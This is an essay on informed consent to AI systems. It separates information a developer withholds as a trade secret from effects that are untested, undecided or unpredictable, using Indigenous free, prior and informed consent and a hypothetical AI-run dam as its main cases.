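# Trade secrecy and unpredictability as separate obstacles to informed consent to AI

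## What informed consent asks for when a community decides about an AI system

Informed consent is agreement that a person gives voluntarily, with the capacity to decide and adequate information about what they are agreeing to. The practice developed in medicine, where over the twentieth century it replaced the custom of trusting the doctor to know best. Whole communities are now asked for similar consent, sometimes about artificial intelligence. Speakers of a small language may have to decide whether a company can train a speech model on recordings of their elders. A town council may have to decide whether software should screen housing applications, and reindeer herders may have to decide whether to accept a data centre on their pasture.

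The consent seeker (the developer, deployer or government that asks for agreement) may leave a community's questions unanswered because it is withholding the answers, often as trade secrets, or because nobody can predict what the system will do once people depend on it. The two cases can look the same to the community, which gets no answer in either. Whether they damage its consent equally depends on what consent does and what it requires.

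### What consent does and what it requires

Consent makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A physician who examines a patient without consent may commit battery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* analyses consent as one party agreeing to another's doing a particular thing under a particular description. Because consent depends on the description, a village that agrees to street cameras for counting cars has not agreed to the use of the same cameras for recognising faces.

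Doctors may not force a safe and useful operation on a patient who refuses it, even if he has misunderstood a medical fact and there is no time to correct him. Some philosophers conclude that a valid refusal requires less information than a valid agreement. If this also holds for communities, a community that cannot get answers about an AI system may decline it, and whoever seeks its consent must supply the missing information. But the medical rule does not automatically extend to communities, because it probably depends largely on the special standing of a person's own body, and because a community's refusal can leave outsiders worse off.

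Valid consent requires the capacity to decide, disclosure by the person asking, understanding by the person agreeing, and voluntariness. Disclosure fails if the person asking lies or tells the truth in a form the listener cannot follow. Even full disclosure does not guarantee understanding. Many participants in medical trials still believe, after a plain explanation, that the trial exists for their own benefit, an error bioethicists call the therapeutic misconception. Consent forms that list every serious risk can also be so long that readers take in less.

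Philosophers disagree about what follows when people do not understand what they are consenting to, despite an honest effort to inform them. On a view associated with Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, these people have not autonomously authorised anything, so their consent fails. Gopal Sreenivasan and others answer that a researcher who gave people a real opportunity to understand has met her obligation. The disagreement matters for AI because a developer can give a community hundreds of accurate pages that only engineers can read. Even on the more lenient view, it would be hard to call that a real opportunity to understand unless the community also had translation, time and someone independent to explain the pages.

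Consent must also be voluntary, which is a separate requirement because people can fully understand an AI system and still not be free to refuse it. Most philosophers define coercion, roughly, as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be unless they agree. If a health service will close a remote clinic unless the villagers accept automated triage, some philosophers would call any agreement involuntary because the villagers have no decent alternative. Others would ask whether the offer itself unfairly takes options away, which they think depends on whether the village was already entitled to its clinic.

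### Material information and trade secrets

A community needs only material information, meaning information that could reasonably change its decision or the conditions it attaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three legal standards for what patients should learn. Under the professional standard, doctors tell patients what doctors customarily disclose. The reasonable person standard covers whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and the individual standard covers whatever the particular patient would find pertinent, given her own and possibly unusual values. US, English and Welsh courts have largely moved away from the professional standard because there was no settled custom to appeal to and judges thought that patients should decide what is pertinent to them.

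The professional standard would do even worse in AI, because developers' own habits, including secrecy, would determine how much they had to disclose. The individual standard seems the best fit for a community. An outsider might mainly want to know how often a speech model gets words wrong, while speakers who reserve certain songs for one family or season may care more about who will store the recordings and who can replay them.

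A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Recipes, customer lists, the composition of a training dataset and the results of an unpublished test can all qualify. Information can qualify even if outsiders need it, so the same fact can be a trade secret and material to a community's decision. A vendor's own figures on how often its software wrongly rejects applicants from one district may well be both. But somebody must have the information for it to qualify, so a developer cannot hold as a trade secret an effect that it does not know about.

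### Free, prior and informed consent

A patient who refuses treatment stops it only for themselves, but if every resident had to agree to software that screens all housing applications, one refusal would stop it for everyone. Few people think a change to traffic rules needs each citizen's consent, even though it affects how many of them die. Somebody therefore has to decide for the group, and the most developed rules for doing so come from Indigenous peoples' right to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC).

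The main text on free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Under it, states need FPIC before they relocate a people (article 10) or store hazardous materials on its land (article 29). They must consult the people to obtain FPIC before they adopt laws or administrative measures that affect it (article 19) or approve projects affecting its lands and resources (article 32). Article 11 covers cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property taken without FPIC, and is the closest to the use of stories and recordings as training data. The Declaration is not a treaty, but UN committees use it to interpret treaties that do bind states. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights similarly held that a state must obtain consent, not merely consult, for large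 projects that significantly affect a people's territory.

Two UN expert bodies have explained what this means in practice. The Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, did so in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018). The Working Group on Business and Human Rights did so in guidance on business activities, which the UN Human Rights Council (2026) scheduled for debate in June. *Orientações sobre o direito dos povos indígenas ao consentimento livre* (2026) is a Portuguese translation of that guidance.

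The Expert Mechanism takes "free" to rule out intimidation, manipulation, and any consultation that restricts a people's access to services it already has. "Prior" means from the design phase onward, before anyone has settled the crucial details. "Informed" has the most requirements. The left column below follows the Expert Mechanism, which had mainly land and extractive projects in mind, and the right column illustrates each item for an AI system.

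| What the people should learn | Illustration for an AI system |
| --- | --- |
| Nature, size, pace, reversibility and scope of the project | Whether the operator can remove a voice from a speech model after release |
| Reasons for it | Shorter queues, fewer staff, or data for another product |
| Areas affected | Which villages and services, and where the data centre will stand |
| Social, environmental and cultural impact assessments | Error rates by dialect; the data centre's use of water and power |
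| Compensation or benefit-sharing | Who earns money from a model of the community's language |
| All potential harm and impacts | Misidentification, wrongful refusals, loss of local work |

An agreement should also state the project's duration, and the parties should review and renew consent during the project. The information has to be objective, accurate and clear, in a language the people understand, and their institutions need enough resources to handle technical questions without losing their independence. FPIC therefore covers understanding as well as disclosure. The Working Group likewise asks for complete, relevant, clear and accessible information. The last row of the table is difficult to apply to AI because "all the potential harm", read literally, includes harm that no one can yet foresee.

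### Who speaks for the group, and whether refusal binds

The right belongs to the people as a whole. An individual member cannot exercise it or give it away, and the Expert Mechanism argues that dividing it among individuals would defeat its purpose. Each people chooses its own representatives under its own laws and customs, and if a company signs with the wrong representatives, the consent it gets may be worth little. Identifying the correct representatives can be hard where colonial rule broke up the institutions that used to make these decisions.

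Dissenting members are heard and their views recorded, but they have no personal veto. The Expert Mechanism wants the written agreement to include diverging opinions and conditional views, and leaves internal disputes to the people's own procedures. The Working Group adds that companies may not consult selectively or use targeted incentives to split a community, and that a decision loses legitimacy if it excludes women, young people, elders or disabled members. This guidance doesn't explain how a dissenting member can stay out of a system that the majority has accepted. Staying out may be impossible with a mine, but it is sometimes possible with AI, since an operator can often leave one family's recordings out of a dataset, and a member may also have separate rights over personal data.

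States and scholars dispute whether the power to withhold consent amounts to a veto. In *Indigenous Peoples' Rights and the Role of Free, Prior and Informed Consent*, the UN Global Compact, a UN initiative for businesses, notes that governments and Indigenous peoples interpret FPIC differently. It takes no definitive view of FPIC's legal status, but says the right to be consulted is firmly established. The Expert Mechanism considers the word "veto" a distraction. It says a state that goes ahead after a refusal enters a legal grey area and must prove that overriding the people's rights is necessary and proportionate. It cites James Anaya, a former UN Special Rapporteur, for the view that commercial purposes alone are not a valid public objective. Practice is less strict. In a 2017 case, Norway's Supreme Court counted the Sámi Parliament's participation as a point in favour of a state decision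 to which the Parliament had not consented.

The two UN bodies also differ on when a people's consent is necessary at all, and the difference may matter more for software than for dams. In 2018 the Expert Mechanism described a sliding scale, on which a project needs consent if it is likely to have a significant, direct impact on a people's life or land. The Working Group rejects any general threshold of harm and holds that consent is necessary whenever a decision may adversely affect Indigenous peoples' rights. A dam that floods a valley meets both tests, but a chatbot in a clinic, or a speech model trained on public broadcasts, could affect rights without having a "significant, direct impact". The Working Group does not treat refusal as an unconditional power to block a project forever. A refusal applies to one proposal at one time, and the company may return with a better one after an interval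 that respects the people's wishes.

Towns, neighbourhoods and patient groups have no comparable right under international law. The UN Global Compact has described Indigenous peoples as having special international rights that other communities lack, although elsewhere it prefers to call these universal rights applied to Indigenous circumstances. The Inter-American Court has extended its rule to tribal peoples, so the right is not limited to peoples described as Indigenous. The title of a UN Food and Agriculture Organization manual, listed in the University of Colorado's *Free, Prior and Informed Consent Due Diligence*, describes such consent as "an indigenous peoples' right and a good practice for local communities". A town has whatever powers national law gives it, for example over planning permission or its own purchasing. It can require information before using those powers, but it usually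 cannot claim that an AI system is unlawful merely because nobody obtained its informed consent.

### What UN bodies have said about AI

The fullest UN treatment of FPIC and AI is the Expert Mechanism's draft study *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (May 2025). It defines Indigenous data broadly, as information in any format that is about Indigenous peoples, comes from them or may affect them. Governance of this data, as the study describes it, covers its use in generative AI and both individual and collective consent. In the annexed advice, the Expert Mechanism tells states and the private sector to ensure adherence to FPIC in their work on AI with Indigenous peoples.

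The study is stronger on the data that goes into a system than on the system's effects on people. It does report that facial recognition in New Zealand supermarkets has misidentified Māori customers, and that a land-records digitisation programme in India dispossessed Adivasi communities because it made no allowance for collective ownership. But the Expert Mechanism comes closest to a disclosure rule on data collection, where it says Indigenous peoples should learn the purpose, methods and potential uses. It does not list what a developer must tell a community about a finished model, such as its error rates or known failures.

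The Working Group's guidance of June 2026 helps to fill that gap because it applies to businesses in general, including AI developers and data-centre operators. Companies and their investors must make sure that FPIC is in place, and stays in place, wherever operations or contracts under their control may affect Indigenous peoples' rights. The Working Group accepts limits on how a consent process runs, but not limits that undermine the right to give or withhold consent. Any secretive vendor will raise the question of whether a confidentiality claim is an acceptable limit.

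Individual speakers and writers have gone further. At an Expert Mechanism panel on AI, Maren Nystad Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway said that FPIC must apply across the entire life of AI systems, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. She also pointed to the pressure that large data centres already put on Sámi territory. A September article in the UN Chronicle (United Nations, 2026), which gives its authors' views and not the UN's, makes a similar case for consent in design, deployment, evaluation and revision. Its proposal would require developers to return to the community when they revise a model and explain what has changed.

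## How to tell withheld information from untested and unpredictable effects

Information is withheld if the developer knows it and could disclose it but does not. An effect is unpredictable if nobody knows enough now to predict it and no feasible test would reveal it before the decision about consent. Many unanswered questions fit neither description. An effect is untested if nobody knows it but a feasible test would reveal it before that decision. A matter is undecided if it is open only because the developer has not yet made a choice, such as what to include in a future update.

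### Sorting questions about a dam

Suppose a village lives by fishing a river below a hydroelectric dam. A company has built an AI system that would set how much water the dam releases each hour, and it asks the village to accept the system. Too large a release can sweep away nets and the people tending them, and too small a release can strand young fish. The villagers have sent the company a list of questions and received no answers. They can put each one through a short test:

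1. Would opening the developer's files answer the question? If so, the developer is withholding the information.
2. If not, would a feasible test before the decision answer it? If so, the effect is untested.
3. If not, does the answer depend on a choice the developer has yet to make? If so, the matter is undecided.

Information about an effect is withheld if it is in the company's files but the company hasn't disclosed it. If it isn't in the files, the effect is untested if a test could reveal it and unpredictable if no test could. "Files" has to include what employees know and could write down, or a company could avoid the charge of withholding by keeping poor records. "Test" has to include any practical inquiry, from a computer simulation to a conversation with a river biologist.

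| What the villagers ask | What would answer it | Barrier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which years of river records did the company use as training data? | The company's files | Withheld |
| How did the system do in the company's flood tests? | The company's files | Withheld |
| What has gone wrong on another river where the system already runs? | The incident log that the company keeps | Withheld |
| Who can overrule the system at night? | The company's operating plan | Withheld |
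| How will it behave in a long drought? | A simulation of past droughts, which nobody has run | Untested |
| Will hourly changes in flow strand young fish? | Some weeks of trial releases while people count fish | Untested |
| What will the next model update change? | A choice the company has not made | Undecided |
| Will electricity prices ever influence the releases? | A choice the company has not made | Undecided |
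| How will it interact with automated irrigation pumps and power trading? | A joint simulation, but only for systems that already exist | Partly untested, partly unpredictable |
| On which night will it first misjudge a flood? | Nothing available before the decision | Unpredictable |
| How will it change fishing customs over twenty years? | Nothing available before the decision | Unpredictable |

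An answer counts as withheld whether or not the company has a good reason to keep it secret. For instance, the villagers have no obvious need to know how engineers log in to the gate controls.

The next update is undecided only while the company has made no plans for it. Plans it has made but not shared are withheld information. If engineers have written the update but nobody has tried it on drought data, its behaviour in a drought is an untested effect. Faber, Manstetten and Proops (1992), in *Humankind and the Environment*, separate two everyday questions about the future, "What is going to happen?" and "What shall we do?". An undecided update belongs under the second, so the company can make a promise about it before it has any plans to disclose. For example, it could promise to install no update before repeating the flood tests. A promise about fishing customs in twenty years would be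 much less reliable, because those customs also depend on fish prices, on who moves away and on what the villagers come to want.

Faber and colleagues also argue that some ignorance comes from the subject matter itself. Economies and ecosystems keep producing new possibilities, so even a full description of them today would not be enough to predict their long-run course. Chaotic systems are another source of ignorance, because the slightest difference in starting conditions leads to an unrelated outcome. If the dam, the pumps and the electricity market behaved chaotically together, a joint simulation might show the range of possible outcomes but not which one will occur on the real river.

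### Whose knowledge, by what date, and in how much detail

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant about it, and as essentially opaque to them if their nature makes such knowledge impossible. San Pedro notes in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that, under these definitions, a process can be opaque to one person but clear to another, and can become clear to the same person later. Unpredictability, as defined here, is harder to establish than basic opacity because it depends on what everyone knows and what every feasible test could show. It is weaker than essential opacity because it does not rule out people learning more after the decision.

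An item can change category over time. Drought performance is untested in March because nobody has run the simulation. The company runs it in April but doesn't disclose the result, so by May the information is being withheld from the villagers.

Whether a test is feasible also depends on the date of the decision, which the company may set. A count of young fish across two spawning seasons is impossible if the village must vote in six weeks but straightforward if it can vote in two years. A company could therefore turn an untested effect into an "unpredictable" one by setting an early deadline. To prevent this, "feasible" must mean possible within the time the village could reasonably be expected to wait. Cost raises the same problem. A test that would bankrupt the project is not feasible, but a test that would only reduce its profit is, and people will disagree about the cases in between.

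Whether an effect is unknown also depends on whose knowledge is counted. The company's engineers may not know how a sudden drop in the river affects eels, while an old fisherman may have seen the effect every time a previous operator closed the gates. Faber and colleagues use the term "personal ignorance" when a person lacks information that their society has, and "communal ignorance" when the whole society lacks it but research could supply it. The company's ignorance about eels is personal. The company can reduce it by asking the fisherman, and it would be wrong to tell the village that the effect is unpredictable.

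The level of detail also causes confusion, because someone can know how often a system fails without knowing when it will fail next. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps. The agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, and solved one nine times and the other once. A forecaster who knew only these rates, comparing a failed attempt with a successful one drawn at random from all twenty, would rate the failed one as riskier 90% of the time (counting ties as half). If both attempts were at the same task, she could only guess. In the paper's larger datasets, monitors that used data from the early part of each attempt scored only 0.50 to 0.55, on a scale where 0.50 is chance.

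The company may know that its system misjudges two floods in a hundred without knowing which two. It could tell the villagers the error rate from its files, but nobody can tell them whether the system will misjudge a flood on the night of the spring festival.

The conditions under which the system tends to fail are often a more useful level of detail than the overall rate or the single night. *PredictaBoard* (2025) illustrates this with two pedestrian-detection systems for cars. One works reliably by day but often fails at night, while the other has a better average but fails at random. The first can be safer, because its driver knows when to take over. Fishers might likewise prefer a dam system that errs mostly during snowmelt, when they can stay off the river, to one that errs half as often but at any time of year.

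Individual outcomes can sometimes be forecast, too. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes earlier work that predicted language models' performance across more than 100 tasks better than the models' own confidence did. The paper also cites a finding by Carlini that people were only marginally better than chance at predicting how GPT-4 (2023) would perform. A statistical method may therefore predict an outcome that people cannot, and someone should try one before anyone calls the outcome unpredictable.

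### How much a test can settle

Testing can help estimate the chance of a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen. Naturalists face a similar problem when they have recorded many animals and want to estimate the chance that the next one belongs to a new species. The usual method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is to divide the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. If engineers simulate 1,000 days on the river and 12 kinds of failure occur exactly once each, the chance that the next day brings a new kind is roughly 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

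The basic estimate assumes that the engineers fixed the number of days in advance. If they keep checking the figure and stop when it looks low enough, its usual margin of error no longer holds. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs an upper limit that stays valid whenever the tester stops. The tester chooses a tolerance ε and an error rate α, and the method finds a stopping time T at which P(R_T < ε) ≥ 1 − α, where R_T is the chance that the next run after T shows an unseen kind of failure. With ε at 1% and α at 5%, at least 95% of test programmes run this way would stop with that chance below 1%.

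This estimate is informative but limited. If the days were independent, a 1% daily chance of a new kind of failure would become about 63% over 100 days (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The estimate also doesn't cover what the failure will be or how much damage it will do. The basic method assumes that the system will meet the same mix of situations in use as in testing. Li and colleagues extend it to mixes that differ in known ways, but that would not help if a new reservoir upstream changed a river five years later. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) points out that organisations only have time to test some of the tasks that a system will eventually face. An average score on those tests is weak evidence about cases unlike the ones tested.

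"What else could go wrong?" is two questions. The first is how likely a new kind of failure is under present conditions, which is untested but which the company can measure. The second is what the failure will be, which is unpredictable at the time of the decision.

Under the three-question test, an effect counts as unpredictable if nobody can name a feasible inquiry that would finish before the decision. People can debate that now, and the label is provisional. If someone proposes a workable experiment next week, it no longer applies. The test doesn't require proof that an effect is unpredictable in principle, which may be impossible. Faber and colleagues argue that people can tell reducible from irreducible ignorance only afterwards, once research has succeeded in reducing it. They give nuclear fusion as an example of a problem that may or may not be solved.

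The test also sorts only the questions that somebody has thought to ask. *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (Wynne, 2019), a set of lecture slides, separates uncertainty, where people may know the possible effects but not their probabilities, from ignorance, where they do not know some key effects and so cannot frame the right questions. Its main example is CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. Experts approved them in the 1960s without knowing that the gases would drift into the stratosphere or what they would do there. It also reproduces an exchange from a 2001 public meeting in London, where a UK biotechnology commission asked the chair of the committee on genetically modified organisms about "unknown unknowns". The chair answered that it was impossible to respond without a clear indication of which unknowns were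 meant. Such effects are unpredictable under the definition given here, but the villagers' table will never include them.

### Burrell's three kinds of opacity

The best-known classification of the causes of opacity comes from Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016). It examines systems that classify and rank people or things, such as spam filters and credit scores, and distinguishes three reasons why they are opaque: intentional secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms at the scale needed to make them useful. The last is usually called complexity. The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* objects that Burrell never defines opacity, and reads her complexity category as a variant of Humphreys's notion of it.

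Intentional secrecy largely matches withheld information, though the villagers also ask about things other than the algorithm, such as the incident log and the night-shift rota. Technical illiteracy is a third barrier. If the company hands over the flood results as a file of hydraulic coefficients, it has disclosed them, but the villagers still cannot use them. Consent then fails because the villagers don't understand the results, and they need someone who can interpret the file.

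Complexity, which is easily mistaken for unpredictability, concerns how a system reaches its output. Most of the villagers' questions concern what the output will be and what it will do to them. A neural network may have an excellent record over thousands of simulated floods even if nobody can explain it. Even a rule as simple as "open the second gate above four metres" may change village life in ways that nobody can foresee. Burrell's scheme does not cover untested effects or undecided matters, which is reasonable because she was explaining why people cannot see into a system, not what they should know before accepting one.

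In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone uses nearly the same three kinds and warns against giving complexity too much weight. He writes that "hard to explain fully" differs from "impossible to scrutinise at all", because engineers can still describe the data, the error rates and the tests. His main example is nH Predict, a tool that an American insurer used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to a lawsuit, fewer than one patient in 500 appealed a denial, and roughly nine in ten of the appealed denials were reversed. Both figures were available to the company, which could have reported them without understanding how the model worked.

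### Why knowing the weights is not knowing the behaviour

A modern AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The law blog Written Description (2025) notes that weights could be trade secrets. But a company that holds the weights may not know everything its model will do, so if it fails to mention some behaviour, it is not necessarily withholding information.

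With the weights, the company can enter a river level and a rainfall forecast, run the model and see how much water it would release. To learn about a different storm it has to run the model again, and there are far more combinations of storm, season and reservoir level than anyone could try. Reading the weights directly is little help to a person. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) observes that neither users nor engineers can currently follow the steps behind a language model's output in real time, and leaves open how far this is a physical limit and how far a decision about cost. If the company has never run the model on a drought, it does not know what the model would do in one, so the effect is untested rather than withheld.

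Some effects that are unpredictable now may become predictable as researchers get better at reading weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) cites work by Unterthiner and colleagues, who predicted the performance of trained networks from statistics of their weights alone, accounting for at least 98% of the variation. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes the Weight Oracles project as a language model that diagnoses properties of small models, such as hidden backdoors, from their raw weights. A method that did this reliably for a large model would move some questions from unpredictable to untested. But predicting overall performance falls far short of predicting what a model will do in a particular situation. The main alternative is to study a model's internal activity while it runs, but *Weight Oracles* points out that researchers cannot find a hidden behaviour this way unless they know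 which inputs trigger it.

Publishing the weights would not reveal everything in the company's files. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), open weights are enough for evaluating and comparing models, but studying how training data shaped a model often requires the data itself or copies of the model saved earlier in training. The villagers could have every weight and still not know whether the company trained the system on data from the years before the last big flood. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats access, openness and documentation as independent of whether anyone can analyse a model's computations. For example, a company can publish a model that nobody understands or keep a simple rule secret.

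### Hard cases

Suppose a technician at the company knows that one river gauge reads too low when it ices over, and a programmer knows that the system relies heavily on that gauge. They have never spoken, so nobody at the company realizes that the system may release too much water in a cold spring. Whether this risk counts as withheld or untested depends on how much work it would take to combine the two facts. If one meeting would be enough, the risk is best treated as withheld, because the company asks for consent as a single body and only it can bring its staff together. If it would take months of new modelling, the effect is untested, but the villagers can still ask immediately for the two separate facts, since somebody at the company knows each of them. In either case, the company may not have meant to hide anything, which matters for blame but leaves the village equally uninformed.

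A developer may also hold a result that it does not believe. In Wynne's account of the ozone hole, NASA's satellites had been measuring ozone, but an automated filter treated changes as large as the real one as false data. NASA therefore missed the hole, and at first denied the findings of the scientists who reported it in 1985. Suppose that in one of the company's flood simulations the system emptied the reservoir overnight, and the engineers blamed a bug in the simulator. The engineers may be right, but the company would still be withholding information if it left the run out of its report, because its files record what happened in the simulation. Whether the system will empty the real reservoir is untested until someone fixes the simulator and repeats the run. The company can report the result along with its reasons for distrusting it. The NASA case is also a reason to ask for raw records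 as well as reports, since an institution can hold a measurement that none of its staff has noticed.

The hardest case is a developer that avoids a test because it fears the result. A company that skips the drought simulation for this reason has no drought result to withhold. Faber and colleagues call ignorance "closed" when people are unaware of it or deliberately suppress their awareness of it, and they consider closed ignorance a great barrier to solving environmental problems. Cofone treats a company's lack of performance data to share as a red flag.

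When a company deliberately avoids testing drought performance, that performance is untested, while the decision not to test it, along with any emails explaining why, is withheld. The villagers can then ask for both the emails and the simulation. If "nobody knows" were a single category, the company could avoid both requests by never running a test that might embarrass it. Courts sometimes treat people who avoid learning a fact as if they had known it, and one could argue that the company should count as knowing too. That rule is sensible for assigning blame, but it would not give the village any drought figures.

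## When withheld information invalidates consent

Suppose the dam company has run its flood tests, and in one of them the system opened the gates too late. The company leaves this test out of its report. The villagers read the report, vote to accept the system, and hear about the failed test a year later. There is a short argument that the company never had their consent:

1. Anyone who seeks consent owes the other party the material information they hold.
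2. A consent seeker who withholds such information steers the other party's decision.
3. A decision that someone has steered in this way does not authorise the act.

If the premises hold, the vote did not give the company permission to run the system, even though the villagers were competent, faced no threats and understood every page they read. Philosophers who agree that hiding a risk can invalidate consent disagree about why, and the reason affects which secrets invalidate it.

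### Two volunteers who know the same things

*Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013) provides the strongest support for the argument. It describes two imaginary trials of a drug with four risks, A to D. In both trials, the researcher tells the volunteer about A and B and warns that there may be unknown risks. In the first trial, nobody has discovered C or D, so the researcher has disclosed every risk she knows about. In the second, the researcher also knows about C but doesn't disclose it. Only the first volunteer's consent seems valid, even though both volunteers are competent, nobody has threatened them, and they understand the same facts. The trials differ only in whether the researcher withholds a risk she knows about.

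In the same way, a fault in the dam system would count against the villagers' consent if the company had hidden it, but not if nobody had found it.

The usual view, that researchers must disclose facts because volunteers must understand them, has trouble with the two trials. If valid consent required people to understand everything relevant to their decision, nobody could consent to a trial of a new drug, since nobody yet knows all its effects. One could require them to understand only what the researcher knows. But whether a volunteer understands what he is agreeing to depends on what is in his own mind, and it is hard to see why the researcher's knowledge should affect that. A later paper, *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021), also rejects a third version, which requires the volunteer to understand whatever he could find out.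 Suppose an acquaintance of his has read an unpublished study that mentions risk C. The volunteer could have learned about C from the acquaintance, but it would be odd if that alone invalidated his consent.

They conclude that disclosure and understanding are separate requirements, needed for different reasons. Disclosure stops the person asking for consent from taking control of the decision. Understanding matters because giving consent is an act, and people can't perform it without knowing what they are doing. A person must understand that someone is asking for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what it would permit. A villager who signs what she thinks is a fishing licence has not consented to anything, even if the company was frank with her. If she knows she is letting an AI system run the gates, her consent may well be valid even if she skips the chapter on floods.

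The disclosure requirement usually covers much more. Millum and Bromwich argue that the person seeking consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it is relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. They call failing to do so "fraudulent disclosure", even if she didn't intend to defraud anyone.

The requirement covers only what the seeker knows, but it does not excuse ignorance. Bromwich and Millum argue that a researcher who misses a risk widely reported in the medical literature has failed in her professional duty to keep up with her field. She has not controlled the volunteer's decision, however, so his consent may still be valid. They argue that a researcher does exercise illegitimate control if she chooses not to learn something that she has reason to believe would matter to him. By the same reasoning, the company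 that skips the drought simulation because it fears the result is exercising illegitimate control over the village's decision.

### Whether withholding has to steer the decision

Tom Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), thinks that failing to disclose information often falls short of controlling someone's choice. A researcher who doesn't hand out information sheets because he believes that nobody reads them has neglected a duty, but it is a stretch to say that he controls or defrauds his volunteers. Likewise, a professor who writes a sloppy course description has a bad influence on her students' choices without controlling them.

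Dougherty's own account starts from an example by the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian who takes a shortcut across the site is injured. The officials can say "you chose to walk there" only if they publicised the danger and took reasonable steps to reduce it. Dougherty generalises that if someone makes a choice because you failed in your duty to help them decide, you can't use that choice to justify interfering with their body or property. A physician who doesn't mention that removing the prostate causes sterility therefore can't rely on the signature of a patient who would have refused if told.

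Dougherty's principle leads to the same conclusions about innocent ignorance. He compares a researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900, when nobody knew that radioactivity was dangerous, with one who did so in 2000 without disclosing the danger. Only the second patient can complain that the researcher failed to inform him.

On this account the argument no longer needs its second premise. The company owed the village the result of the failed test so that the village could decide well. The village agreed because it didn't get that result, so the company can't appeal to the agreement. This version of the argument is safer for AI because it also covers a company in which one department failed to pass the result to another. Bromwich and Millum don't require bad intentions, but they do require that the party seeking consent withhold the fact voluntarily, which a village would find hard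 to prove.

Dougherty limits the first premise, however, because some duties of disclosure exist for public accountability. He imagines a politician who illegally conceals a campaign donation and then goes to dinner at the house of a neighbour who would never have invited him had she known. The politician has done wrong, but he isn't trespassing. Similarly, if the dam company broke a law on publishing its lobbying expenses, that alone wouldn't invalidate the village's consent. The omission would invalidate consent only if the company owed the village that information to help it decide about the dam.

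### Ignorance without deception

James Stacey Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that ignorance can undermine a person's consent while leaving her autonomy, or self-direction, intact. He describes three physicians who prescribe a drug for high blood pressure to patients who would refuse any drug with sexual side effects. Physician A knows that the drug has these effects and lies about them so that her patient will take it. Physician B believes that it has none. Physician C knows about the effects but, out of laziness, gives her patient an incomplete list of side effects that someone else wrote. She doesn't care whether he takes the drug, and she would tell him the truth if he asked. Taylor holds that only A usurps her patient's autonomy, because only A intends to control what he decides.

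Taylor argues that consent is more demanding because a person consents on condition that the world is a certain way. The side effects are a deal-breaker, a fact that would have led the patients to refuse. According to Taylor, a person who doesn't know about a deal-breaker concerning the thing itself has not consented to it, so none of the three patients consented, including B's. Taylor also discusses an example from Dougherty's earlier work, in which Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis. Courtney is unwilling to store anything that belonged to a dictator, but she agrees because she doesn't know the skis were Stalin's. Taylor concludes that Courtney did not consent to store them. If Candace didn't know their history either, she is blameless, but Courtney still has not consented.

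This challenges the argument from withholding, because it makes innocent ignorance as damaging to consent as a secret. Taylor could partly reply that the first volunteer in the drug trials heard that there might be unknown risks, so when she agreed, she arguably had in mind a gamble that included bad surprises. The second volunteer heard the same warning, but she would naturally take it to cover risks that the researcher didn't know about.

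On Taylor's account, deception can also deprive real consent of its authority. Suppose Jenny tricks someone into agreeing to date Jill by falsely saying that Jack isn't interested. Taylor says this person has consented to date Jill, since they have no false belief about Jill, but the consent lacks authority because Jenny directed it. A buyer would be in a similar position if a vendor won the contract by lying about a competitor's product.

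The table compares how the accounts treat a fault that would have led the village to refuse the dam system. "Control" stands for Bromwich and Millum's account, "duty" for Dougherty's and "deal-breaker" for Taylor's.

| What happened | Control | Duty | Deal-breaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company hid the fault to win the vote | Invalid | Invalid | No consent, and the company usurped the village's autonomy |
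| The company knew, but passed on a supplier's incomplete list out of laziness | Invalid | Invalid | No consent, though the village directed itself |
| Nobody had discovered the fault | Valid | Valid, if the village understood the main known risks and its options | No consent, unless the village had accepted unknown faults |

All three theories of consent give the same result in the first two rows, so the village can object to a hidden fault without first settling which theory is right.

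### Void or only defective

Control comes in degrees. As Bromwich and Millum observe, a thief who threatens to kill his victim controls her more than one who threatens to tweak her nose. They leave open how much control invalidates consent, and add that controlling someone's decision without permission is wrong even when the consent is still valid.

Dougherty's principle suggests that withheld information invalidates consent when the person agreed because they lacked it. If the village would have refused had it known about the failed test, its consent is void, and the company has run the system without permission since the first day. If the village would have agreed on the same terms anyway, the company has treated it negligently but has permission.

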